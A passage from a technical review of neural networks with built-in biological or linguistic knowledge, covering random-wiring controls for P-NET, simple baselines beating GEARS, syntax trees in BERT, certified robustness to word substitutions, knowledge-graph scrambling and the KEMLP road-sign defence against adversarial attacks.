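Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore subtract each unit's score under shuffled labels from its real score. A positive difference means that the unit matters more than the wiring alone would predict. AR and MDM4 kept positive scores, while TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes, got a negative one. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on four kinds of cancer. The correction lowered the correlations between scores for different cancers from 0.55 to 0.83 down to −0.02 to 0.47, which suggests that it makes the scores more specific to each disease.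 However, subtracting one noisy score from another would also lower the correlations.

The correction is useful to a biologist who wants to learn about cancer, but less useful to a doctor who wants to know why the network classified a tumour as advanced. P-NET may depend heavily on TP53, in which case a high original score would faithfully explain its output, even if that dependence comes from the wiring.

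Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), from the group that developed P-NET, tested its gene scores on data where the right answer was known, in the preprint *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*. They randomly divided real tumour data into two classes and changed how often one gene was mutated in one class. Whenever P-NET predicted the class better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. When the classes did not differ, the gene still tended to rank higher if it was mutated more often, so rankings from a model that predicts badly are weak evidence of which genes matter.

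Other simulations showed that P-NET gives more weight to signals from single genes than to signals in how genes vary together. With 10,000 samples, it recovered about 80% of the genes that carried only a joint signal. When other genes also carried a very strong signal of their own, that share fell to 60%. A low score therefore doesn't show that a gene is irrelevant, especially if the gene acts only in combination with others.

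### Networks with random wiring

P-NET's advantage over a fully connected network could come from its biological wiring or simply from having fewer connections. A scrambled-knowledge control, which is a randomly wired network with the same number of connections, can separate the two explanations. Two studies ran this test on P-NET and reached different conclusions.

In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) shuffled P-NET's masks while keeping the number of weights the same. Over 30 training runs, P-NET with its real wiring was significantly better than the shuffled version at identifying metastatic cancer without false alarms. They concluded that the biological information was important to P-NET's accuracy.

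Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested 15 models, including P-NET. They replaced the real links with random ones, kept the number of connections per unit and compared both versions on 20 random divisions of the data. The table shows six of the models, with a range where they randomised different parts of the network:

| Model and task | Measure | Real pathways | Random links |
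|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET, prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| PINNet, Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG, cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PASNet, cancer survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| BINN, disease type from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937–0.958 |
| PathDNN, response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

Three models were significantly better with random pathways, though only by 0.005 to 0.013, and none was significantly better with real ones. The settings came from the original models or from tuning with the real pathways, which should have favoured the real wiring. A lucky choice of random links is also unlikely to explain the result, because 30 randomisations of five models gave similar averages.

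The results of both P-NET studies are compatible with a small benefit from Reactome, even though their conclusions differ. Pedersen and colleagues varied the starting weights but tested on the same 102 patients, so the advantage they found could be specific to those patients. Caranzano and colleagues varied the patients, and all three random versions of P-NET scored slightly lower than the real one, but the differences were smaller than the variation between splits of the data. Pedersen and colleagues don't report keeping the number of connections per unit the same, so their shuffling may have removed more than the biological content.

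Across all 15 models, the evidence suggests that sparse wiring matters more than correct wiring. When Caranzano and colleagues deleted between 60% and 99% of the connections at random, the sparsity level found in the pathway databases was never significantly better than the best alternative, and for two of five models it was significantly worse.

### What random wiring means for the explanations

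The randomly wired networks also produced convincing explanations. With the real wiring, 21 of DeepKEGG's 100 most important features were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 with random wiring. Known Alzheimer's genes contributed significantly to PINNet's predictions with both real and random wiring.

The inputs keep their real gene names in both versions of the network, and a gene that differs between sick and healthy people is useful for prediction however the network is wired. Rediscovering a known disease gene is therefore evidence that the network learned from the data, but not that its pathway units have biological meaning.

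Caranzano and colleagues compared the rankings of input features, not of pathways, so they didn't directly test whether the real pathway units are informative. Training also gives reason to doubt that they are, because it determines which of the genes allowed by the mask a unit actually uses. If training changed gene C's weight in the earlier example from 0.9 to 0.01, the "DNA repair" unit would depend almost entirely on gene B. It would then be a poor measure of the pathway it is named after, which breaks the second premise of the argument for explainability.

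P-NET also violates the third premise, that the output has no route around the named parts. Each layer makes its own prediction and the final answer is their average, so the gene layer can influence the answer without going through any pathway. Pedersen and colleagues found that P-NET performed about as well with two named layers as with six, so the higher-level processes seem to add little to its accuracy.

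Individual patients may also get different predictions depending on which biological knowledge the designers build in. Pedersen and colleagues compared P-NET with a network built on a map of gene interactions in particular tissues. The two were similarly accurate overall, but their predicted probabilities of metastasis differed by at least 10% for 50 of the 102 patients. The networks differed in architecture as well as knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the disagreement.

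Few developers check for such problems. Esser-Skala and Fortelny looked at 25 biology-inspired models and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly and only one whose developers had compared its explanations with those from shuffled labels. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers. Of these, 54 compared a model with neural networks without built-in biology, but only 22 compared it with other biologically informed designs. About half of the models tabulated in the review contain fully connected layers with no biological meaning, often without a clear reason. Selby and colleagues still consider the approach promising, but found no standard benchmarks and surprisingly little work on how the choice of database affects the results.

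### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

In a perturbation experiment, biologists switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes responds. Testing every pair of genes would take far too many experiments, so a model that could predict the results would be useful. GEARS makes these predictions using a graph that links genes with similar functions in the Gene Ontology. The graph should let it predict the effect of changing a gene that was not changed in its training data. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that GEARS outperformed the alternatives tested.

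Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared GEARS and six other deep learning models with much simpler methods. For pairs of genes, the main baseline just adds up the two separate effects:

prediction = (activity after changing A) + (activity after changing B) − (normal activity)

If a third gene's normal activity is 5 on a logarithmic scale, and it rises to 7 after a change to gene A and to 6 after a change to gene B, the additive formula predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 for both changes together. The seven deep models learned from 100 single changes and 62 pairs, and were tested on another 62 pairs. All of them had substantially larger errors than the additive formula, which used no data on pairs.

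The formula can't predict interactions, where two changes together have a surprising effect. None of the deep models detected interactions better than a baseline that always predicts normal activity, although knowledge of gene functions ought to give a model an advantage over the formula there.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested the models' predictions for genes that had not been changed in the training data, the task for which GEARS needs its graph. Neither GEARS nor the other deep models consistently outperformed a linear model, or even a baseline that always predicts the average response. When the linear model was given GEARS's information about gene functions, it did at least as well as GEARS. Only a linear model pretrained on a separate set of perturbation experiments consistently outperformed all the other methods.

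These results show that the gene-function graph was not enough to make GEARS better than very simple methods. The comparison didn't include GEARS with a scrambled graph, so it can't rule out that gene-function knowledge is useful. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

Later work has mostly supported them. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as GEARS and two other deep models across ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report a simple baseline that outperforms the leading deep models. But the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer benchmarks where large pretrained models do better on certain measures, and leaves the question open. Those results concern models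 that learn from millions of cells, so they offer little support for hand-curated gene functions.

### Resistance to attack

None of the experiments above included an adversarial attack. Esser-Skala and Fortelny use "robustness" to mean that explanations stay the same when training is repeated, which is different from resisting adversarial examples.

A natural threat model here would let an attacker falsify a few entries in a patient's genetic record. The usual attack limits for images would make little sense, because a gene either has a certain mutation or doesn't. P-NET has about 9,200 genes with three inputs each. If each input is a yes or a no, a tester could try all roughly 27,700 single changes and find out for certain whether any alters the prediction. Checking every pair of changes would take about 380 million runs per patient.

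A mask reduces the number of routes from a gene to the output, which might limit the damage from one false entry. In the three-gene example, suppose the network adds the two pathway units before applying f. A false mutation in gene A then changes the total by 0.8 with the mask and 1.3 without it. But training can make the remaining weights larger, and a random mask removes just as many routes. Genes that belong to many pathways would also remain obvious targets. To show that biological knowledge makes such a network harder to fool, researchers would have to attack the real and randomly wired versions in the same way.

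## Language: grammar, word meaning and knowledge graphs

Some language models with built-in knowledge, unlike the gene networks, have been tested against adversarial attacks. Their designers mainly use parse trees that describe a sentence's grammar, lists of words that can replace each other, and knowledge graphs. Most of the experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or models of a similar age. Today's models are far larger and learn much more from text, so the experiments are better evidence of how such knowledge works than of how much it would add now.

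### What counts as an adversarial example in text

An attacker can brighten a pixel by one level out of 256, but can't make such a tiny change to a word and has to replace, insert, delete or misspell words instead. Text also has no good equivalent of ε, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" can reverse a film review, while a complete paraphrase can leave its meaning intact. So to call an altered text an adversarial example, someone has to judge that people would still give the original answer.

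*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". An ordinary classifier correctly labelled it negative, but labelled it positive after an attack changed "found" to "discovered".

Jia and colleagues only let the attacker use words from a list, so that a person doesn't have to check every altered text. They adapted the list from work by Alzantot and colleagues (2018). Each word has at most eight substitutes, which are its nearest neighbours among word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words). These vectors had already been adjusted so that words with opposite meanings lie far apart. A language model also rules out substitutions that make the sentence much less natural.

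Even with this list, the median review in a standard dataset of IMDB film reviews has 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to test one by one. The attack therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and combines a population of altered reviews.

### Parse trees that steer attention

In the most common kind of parse tree, every word except one points to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "The lawyer saw the actor", both "lawyer" and "actor" point to "saw", the first as its subject and the second as its object.

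Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, built such trees into a network that works out who did what to whom. Each layer of the network has several attention heads. For every word, a head produces weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information the word takes from each of the others. Training normally chooses these weights freely. Strubell and colleagues reserved one head for grammar and added a penalty to the loss for each word:

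−λ · log(weight that the head gives to the word's parent)

If the head gives "saw" a weight of 0.2 when processing "lawyer", the penalty is 1.61λ, and at a weight of 0.9 it is 0.11λ. After training, a user can replace this head's weights with a tree from another program without retraining the network.

The table shows the network's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. One version of the network used simple word vectors, and the other used vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model.

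| Source of the trees | Simple word vectors | ELMo vectors |
|---|---|---|
| No trees | 82.39 | 85.26 |
| The network's own head | 82.24 | 85.35 |
| A separate parsing program | 83.58 | 85.17 |
| Human annotators | 86.81 | 87.63 |

On newspaper articles, the network benefited substantially only from trees that people had drawn. Pretraining reduced this benefit from 4.4 points to 2.4, presumably because ELMo had already learned some of the grammar from text. On other genres, the ELMo version improved from 76.35 to 78.05 with its own trees, so grammar may be more useful for unfamiliar text.

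### Do pretrained models still need trees?

In *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, Glavaš and Vulić (2021) note that the success of language models pretrained without parse trees casts doubt on the traditional view that understanding requires parsing. They investigated this by attaching a parsing component to a pretrained model and training it on annotated sentences, to build knowledge of grammar into the model's weights.

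Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, instead gave BERT a syntax tree for each sentence. A second network passed information between each word and its neighbours in the tree and fed the results into BERT's attention layers. On the same task as Strubell and colleagues, BERT scored 87.48 without trees and 90.97 with human-drawn ones. It scored 87.52 with trees from a parser that found the right parent for 92.7% of words, and 87.36 with trees from a less accurate general-purpose parser.

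On two other tasks, trees helped little or not at all. Even human-drawn trees didn't help BERT find names of people, places and organisations. The other task, identifying the relation between two names, had only automatically produced trees. These raised the score from 77.09 to 77.38 when the second network came after BERT, but lowered it to 72.52 when that network's results fed into the attention layers.

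Sachan and colleagues conclude that automatically generated syntax trees mostly contain information BERT already has. The added architecture can't explain the gain from human-annotated trees, because the same architecture gained almost nothing from automatic ones. The content of the trees therefore mattered, unlike in most of the gene networks, where random wiring worked about as well as real pathways.

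But the human-drawn trees may also reveal part of the answer, because the task is to find the phrases that play a role in an event, and the trees show where phrases begin and end. Strubell and colleagues found that much of the difference between human and automatic trees came from errors at phrase boundaries. The trees also didn't reduce the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar text. BERT's score fell by 6.9% from newspapers to other genres, both with and without them.

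An attention head that points from each word to its parent in the syntax tree is easy to interpret, and replacing its weights changes the network's results. But the other heads also carry information between words, so the tree can't fully explain an answer. Neither Strubell and colleagues nor Sachan and colleagues report testing their models with an adversarial attack.

### Teaching a model to use word order

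Grammar can also enter through the training data. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, trained on 297,000 sentence pairs, was right on 84% of similar new pairs. But it often concluded that "The actor saw the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer saw the actor", apparently because both contain the same words. On a test of such misleading pairs, it was right only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

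Min and colleagues made new training pairs by swapping the subject and object of a sentence. For example, they turned "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the second sentence as not following from the first. Adding 1,215 such pairs raised accuracy on the misleading test to 73%, without reducing accuracy on ordinary pairs.

The improvement extended to constructions that weren't in the new pairs. For example, "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" doesn't imply that the banker called the tourists, and accuracy on examples of this type rose from 33% to 83%. Min and colleagues infer that BERT had already learned much of the relevant grammar, but few of the original training pairs required it. Passive sentences were an exception, and accuracy on them was only 13% after the extra training.

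As a control, much like scrambling the knowledge, they also shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label. This didn't help, so the model must have learned something from the grammatical content of the new pairs. However, the new pairs also made the model less accurate where matching words do indicate the right answer, so part of the gain may come from the model predicting less often that one sentence follows from another.

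The experiment shows that knowledge of grammar can make a model rely less on a shortcut. It doesn't measure adversarial robustness, because the misleading pairs come from fixed templates and nobody searched for the ones most likely to fool a particular model.

### A guarantee against swapped words

Jia and colleagues tested models against an attacker and also proved a limit on what the attacker could do. Their method computes the range of possible values at each layer in turn, as methods for certifying image classifiers do, but it starts from sets of words instead of ranges of pixel brightness.

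Suppose a model classifies the two-word review "fun film". The attacker may replace "fun" with "amusing" and "film" with "movie". Each word has a vector of two numbers:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| fun | 3 | 2 |
| amusing | 2 | 1 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
| movie | 1 | 1 |

The model adds the two vectors and computes 2 × (first total) − (second total). A score above 0 means "positive". The guarantee takes three steps:

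1. Find the range of each number over the permitted words. The first word of the review has ranges of 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, and the second word has ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 1.
2. Add the ranges. The first total lies between 2 and 4, and the second between 1 and 3.
3. Compute the lowest possible score, which is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1.

Since the lower bound of 1 is above 0, no permitted substitution can make the review negative. The lowest score of any actual version is 3, for "amusing film". The bound is lower because the calculation combines the lowest first total with the highest second total, which no pair of words produces. If the model required a score above 2 to label a review positive, the method would fail to certify this review, although all four versions would be positive.

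During training, Jia and colleagues minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the ranges allow. They also trained a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that the ranges fit the permitted words more closely. Without this layer, a convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for development.

The table gives the results for a convolutional network on film reviews and for a simpler network on pairs of sentences:

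| Training | Reviews, under attack | Reviews, certified | Sentence pairs, under attack | Sentence pairs, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| With four altered copies of each example | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| With the range-based loss | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the last network in the table, the true robust accuracy on reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. Accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

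The same word list was much more effective when used in the loss than when used to add training data. Four altered copies are a tiny sample of the 10³¹ possible versions, whereas the ranges cover all of them. However, the attacker's substitutes came from the same list used in training. The method is therefore closer to adversarial training, with the list defining the attack, than to making a model robust through knowledge of word meaning.

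Jia and colleagues also considered building the list into the architecture by giving interchangeable words the same vector. This fails because small differences in meaning add up along chains of interchangeable words. Out of 50,000 words, 19,122 would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The model couldn't distinguish these words, just as a rotation-invariant network can't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

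The guarantee only covers listed words, so it doesn't apply to typos, inserted or deleted words, paraphrases, or suitable synonyms missing from the list. If the list wrongly treats two words as interchangeable, training teaches the model to ignore a real difference in meaning.

Deep models are also harder to certify. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with depth and become too wide to be useful for BERT. With a different method, it certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews. It also finds that SAFER, an earlier method that uses random word substitutions, gains some robustness but lowers accuracy on unmodified text from 96% to 82%.

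### How facts from a graph enter a model

To use a knowledge graph, a designer first has to match words in the text to the graph's entities. The simplest way to add the matching facts, called triples, is to write them into the input. For a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, the designer might append "Grumpy Cat type cat". Other methods convert each entity into a vector and combine it with the word vectors inside the model.

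A third design uses a separate network to read the part of the graph that connects a question to a possible answer. The model then computes

score of an answer = classifier(text vector, graph vector)

and chooses the answer with the highest score. The graph network usually gives an attention weight to each path between entities, and many researchers present the path with the highest weight as the model's reason.

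### Scrambling the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether models that use a knowledge graph need its facts to be true. They trained each model with the original graph, froze its weights, then altered every fact in the graph and tested the model again. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and two recommendation tasks.

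The table shows results for MHGRN, a question-answering model, and RippleNet, a film recommender. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives RippleNet's AUC for ranking films, multiplied by 100.

| Graph used in the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph (separate model) | 53.41 | 62.00 | 91.30 |
| Original | 57.21 | 68.00 | 97.46 |
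| Relations swapped between facts | 53.42 | 67.30 | 97.46 |
| Relations replaced by the least plausible ones | 52.22 | 67.60 | 97.45 |
| Facts redirected to unrelated entities | 52.22 | 67.00 | 93.42 |
| All but ten facts deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 | 90.22 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.52 | 67.70 | 97.25 |

On OpenBookQA, the model lost 0.4 points when its graph was reduced to ten facts. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph vector with zeros, the model still scored 66.40, keeping 4.4 of the 6 points it had gained over the model without a graph. Most of that gain therefore didn't come from looking up facts during the test. Training with an additional network may have improved the rest of the model.

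On CommonsenseQA, however, all four simple kinds of scrambling reduced accuracy to about the level of the model without a graph or slightly below it, so the model did depend on something in the original facts. Raman and colleagues' summary, that extensive changes have little or no effect on performance, describes the other tasks better than CommonsenseQA.

The trained program preserved slightly more than half of the gain on CommonsenseQA, which shows that a graph can be useful to the model without making sense to a person. But the program had learned to choose implausible relations that kept the model accurate, so the result doesn't show that arbitrary ones would also work.

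RippleNet seems to use the links between films and other entities, but not the type of relation each link represents. Swapping the relations had no effect on its score, whereas redirecting the links removed about two thirds of the gain from the graph.

### What scrambling means for explanations

If the film recommender displays the path "you liked film A – same director – film B", but would make the same recommendation when the graph said "same composer", then the director wasn't the reason. The scores in the table are averages, so they can't prove that every recommendation stayed the same, but they are good evidence against reading the relation names as reasons. This weakens the argument by Beckh and colleagues that the path from a viewer to a film explains the recommendation, at least for recommenders that don't have to follow the relations.

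Raman and colleagues also asked three people to judge paths from MHGRN. They sampled 30 questions that the model had answered correctly and took the path with the highest attention weight for each possible answer. The raters judged whether a path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, makes sense | CommonsenseQA, relevant | OpenBookQA, makes sense | OpenBookQA, relevant |
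|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Changed by the trained program | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

People rated paths from both the original graph and the scrambled one as mostly irrelevant. The original paths scored barely higher, and the raters agreed with each other only slightly, so the small differences aren't reliable. The ratings show that people don't find the paths plausible as explanations, and the scrambling experiments suggest that the paths aren't faithful either.

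### Training with random facts

Raman and colleagues scrambled the graph only after training. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, used random facts in both training and testing, which makes their experiment a more direct scrambled-knowledge control. They examined five methods on 12 datasets. In each case they compared facts about the entities in the text with facts picked at random from the same source. The table shows F1 scores for four of the methods, averaged over five runs:

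| Method and task | Matching facts | Random facts |
|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 94.00 | 93.89 |
| KeBioLM, finding names of diseases | 87.96 | 88.57 |
| ERNIE, classifying entities | 75.33 | 75.37 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage | 92.34 | 92.39 |

All the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues then replaced the facts with random numbers in three of the methods, and the scores were again nearly the same. They suggest that the models treat added facts as noise. A little noise during training can improve a model, so a knowledge-injection method may beat plain BERT without using any knowledge.

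The experiment tests only fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns a particular task. ERNIE and LUKE had already learned about entities during pretraining, so the versions with random facts may still have benefited from real knowledge in their weights. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that adding knowledge during pretraining has had some success.

They also found a case in which the right facts mattered. They gave each entity one short description of its type, such as "Grumpy Cat cat animal", instead of drawing on all of Wikidata. On FewRel, a test of identifying the relation between two entities, BERT scored 84.89 without added facts, 87.34 with matching descriptions and 83.43 with random ones. Knowing that one entity is a person and the other a city rules out many relations, which may explain the gain. On a second relation test, matching descriptions also scored higher, 66.54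 to 61.04, but the scores with random ones varied too much between runs for a firm conclusion.

In a related experiment, Fu and colleagues found that the advantage of matching facts over random ones generally shrank as they inserted more triples for each entity. A small selection of relevant facts may therefore be more useful than a large graph.

### Facts in a language model's prompt

Designers can also place retrieved facts in a language model's prompt without changing its weights. Fu and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on a sample of relation questions. It answered 88% correctly without added facts, 88% with all the matching Wikidata triples, and 92% with the short descriptions. The gain is small, and the test didn't include random descriptions.

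Retrieval makes an answer easier to check because the system can show which entries it looked up. Suppose someone asks which river flows through Vienna. The system retrieves "Vienna – lies on – Danube", answers "the Danube" and cites the entry. A reader can verify the entry, but the model probably learned the answer during pretraining and might have given it without the entry. A correct citation therefore doesn't show that the model used the cited fact.

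A tester can check whether the cited graph entry determined the model's answer by changing the entry to "Vienna – lies on – Rhine" and asking again. If the model still answers "the Danube", the citation isn't a faithful explanation. If it answers "the Rhine", the citation is faithful, but anyone who can edit the graph can also change the answer.

Faithful citations therefore conflict with robustness to false entries. Raman and colleagues point out that models which tolerate a scrambled graph could be useful when the facts are unreliable. But if a model tolerates false facts because it ignores the graph, the graph can't explain its answers. To be both faithful and robust, a system would have to rely on true entries and reject false ones, which requires evidence from outside the graph, such as a second source or a record of who made each change.

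## Logic rules and object parts as a check on predictions

A system can sometimes check its prediction against other evidence in the same input. For a photograph of a road sign, designers can train separate detectors for the border, colours and lettering, then use logic rules to define which combinations of outputs are consistent. An attacker then has to fool several detectors at once in a way that satisfies the rules.

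### How KEMLP combines detectors with rules

The best-documented defence of this kind is KEMLP, which Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built for 12 types of German road sign. It works in four steps:

1. A main classifier, which is an ordinary convolutional network, looks at the whole picture and names the sign.
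2. Image-processing software cuts the sign out of its background. Eighteen auxiliary models then look for particular features. Some see only the pixels of the border, and others see only the outlines of the content, such as an arrow or the digits "50".
3. Rules connect the features to the signs. A permissive rule gives a sufficient condition, such as "if it is octagonal, it is a stop sign". A preventative rule gives a necessary condition, such as "if it is a stop sign, it is octagonal". Each sign has one rule of each kind.
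4. The system gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities.

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of everything that agrees with it. Leaving out a constant, this is

score = (weight of the main classifier, if it gives this answer) + (weights of all rules this answer satisfies)

and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. An if-then rule is broken only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false.

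Suppose the main classifier has a weight of 1, and each of the two stop-sign rules has a weight of 2. An attack on a photograph of a real stop sign makes the main classifier answer "not a stop sign". The result depends on the octagon detectors:

| Situation | Score for "stop" | Score for "not stop" | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main classifier alone | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Both octagon detectors work | 4 | 3 | 73% |
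| Both octagon detectors fail too | 2 | 5 | 5% |

In the second row, "not stop" breaks the permissive rule because the sign is octagonal, so the system corrects the classifier. In the third row, "stop" breaks the preventative rule, and the system is more confident in the wrong answer than the main classifier was alone.

Gürel and colleagues learned the weights from data. The main classifier is almost perfect on unmodified pictures, so ordinary training would give it nearly all the weight and the rules would have little effect. They therefore randomly changed the main classifier's answer in some training examples, which teaches the system to rely on the auxiliary models when the main classifier is wrong. This also builds in the assumption that attacks fool the main classifier but not the auxiliary models.

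### When more detectors help

Three detectors that vote show how much depends on that assumption. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three detectors make errors independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If an attack lowers each detector to 40%, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, worse than a single detector. Adding more detectors lowers this further, to about 25% with eleven. If the three detectors always fail on the same pictures, the majority is right exactly as often as one detector, whatever their accuracy.

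Gürel and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Their theorem concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a stop sign, with n permissive and n preventative detectors. A detector's truth rate measures how often it gives the useful signal, for example how often a permissive octagon detector responds to stop signs. Its false rate measures how often it misleads, for example by responding to other signs. The theorem combines these rates into

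γ = (a − ½ + T − F) / (n + 1)

where a is the main classifier's accuracy, T is the sum of the truth rates of one kind of detector, and F is the sum of the false rates of the other kind. There is one value of γ for pictures with a stop sign and another for pictures without one, and the theorem uses the lower. The full system is more accurate than the main classifier if

γ > √( 4/(n + 1) × ln(1/(1 − A)) )

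on both unmodified and attacked pictures, where A is the main classifier's average accuracy over the two.

Suppose the main classifier is right on every unmodified picture and wrong on every attacked one, and the two kinds of picture are equally common, so that A is 0.5. If the detectors keep a truth rate of 0.8 and a false rate of 0.2 under attack, the theorem guarantees an improvement with at least 11 detectors of each kind. If an attack changes the truth rate to 0.4 and the false rate to 0.6, γ is negative for any number of detectors, and the theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

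In the experiments, each sign has only one rule of each kind (n = 1). In that case, even perfect detectors meet the condition only if the main classifier is almost always wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the tested system is more robust. KEMLP can still help when the condition isn't met, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The proof also assumes that the detectors make independent errors once the true label and the presence of an attack are known. This is reasonable when errors have accidental causes, such as a scratched border or a badly printed digit, but much less so when an attacker chooses one change to the photograph to fool all the detectors together.

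### What the attacks on KEMLP targeted

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 3,888 pictures with PGD attacks of 1,000 steps, among others. The table shows accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255, with two versions of the main classifier:

| Main classifier | Target of the attack | Main classifier alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Main classifier | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Ordinary training | Copy of the whole system | 60.5% | 76.2% |
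| Adversarial training | Main classifier | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial training | Copy of the whole system | 87.1% | 89.4% |

On unmodified pictures, the rules lowered accuracy slightly with the ordinary classifier, from 99.4% to 98.3%, and raised it with the adversarially trained one, from 93.7% to 96.8%.

The attacks on the main classifier used its gradients but did not account for the 18 auxiliary models. An adversarially trained classifier without rules was right on 71.8% of the pictures, the same as KEMLP with an ordinary classifier. But the attack on the adversarially trained classifier targeted the entire defence, whereas the attack on KEMLP targeted one of its 19 models.

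The software that cuts out the sign doesn't provide gradients, so Gürel and colleagues did not attack the whole system directly. They trained an ordinary network to imitate KEMLP's answers, attacked this copy, and tested KEMLP on the resulting pictures. KEMLP scored 76.2% under this attack and 71.8% under the one aimed at its main classifier, so attacking the copy was less effective, even though the copy was meant to represent every component. The gain from KEMLP also became small when the classifiers were adversarially trained, and in one case, at the larger limit of 32/255, KEMLP scored 1.7 points lower than its main classifier.

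Gürel and colleagues argue that gains under copied attacks show that gradient masking isn't the only source of the robustness. That is fair, but an adaptive attack would approximate the missing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did for defences that round brightness values, and target all 19 models together. Without such a test, 71.8% is only an upper bound on KEMLP's robust accuracy, and the true figure could be much lower.

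The results may also look better than they should because Gürel and colleagues tried eleven settings for the share of altered training examples and reported the best ones in their main tables. But they also report consistent gains with the share fixed at one half, so picking the best settings doesn't explain the whole effect.

KEMLP's most impressive result was on stop signs with stickers. Gürel and colleagues took 40 pictures of stop signs and digitally added stickers that earlier researchers had designed to fool the same main classifier. The ordinary classifier recognised 2 of the 40 signs, and KEMLP recognised 35. A classifier trained specifically against rectangular patches recognised 36 on its own and all 40 as part of KEMLP. Here too, nobody had designed the stickers to fool the auxiliary models.

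Robustness to corruption also improved. With the ordinary classifier, accuracy rose from 76% to 78% in fog, from 58% to 72% when contrast was altered, and from 86% to 90% when brightness was altered. Only these three of the 15 corruption types had substantially reduced the classifier's accuracy.

It isn't clear how much of these gains comes from the rules. KEMLP also adds 18 networks and removes the background before most of them process the image. A scrambled-knowledge control could settle this by keeping the same networks and cut-out images but replacing the named features with arbitrary groups of signs.

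### Parts, scenes and rejected answers

KEMLP is a simple case of recognition by parts because it treats a sign as a border plus content. RPC, described in the survey by Mumuni and Mumuni, applies the idea to objects in general. A part-based model might find the wheels, windows and doors in a picture and then recognise a bus from their arrangement.

How much checking object parts helps against an attacker depends on the threat model. Suppose a model recognises a stop sign from three parts in separate areas of the picture, and an attacker has to spoil all three. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the squares of the changes add up, so an attacker who splits the change equally can change each part by only 0.5/√3, or about 0.29. A sticker that covers only one part leaves the other two intact. But under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount, so changing the border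 doesn't reduce how much they can change the lettering.

This may be one reason why KEMLP did so well against stickers. It also means a good result against stickers doesn't predict a good result against ℓ∞ attacks. And if one network finds all the parts, the attacker has only one set of weights to attack, just as with an ordinary classifier. A convincing test has to include an attack on the part detectors and the final classifier together.

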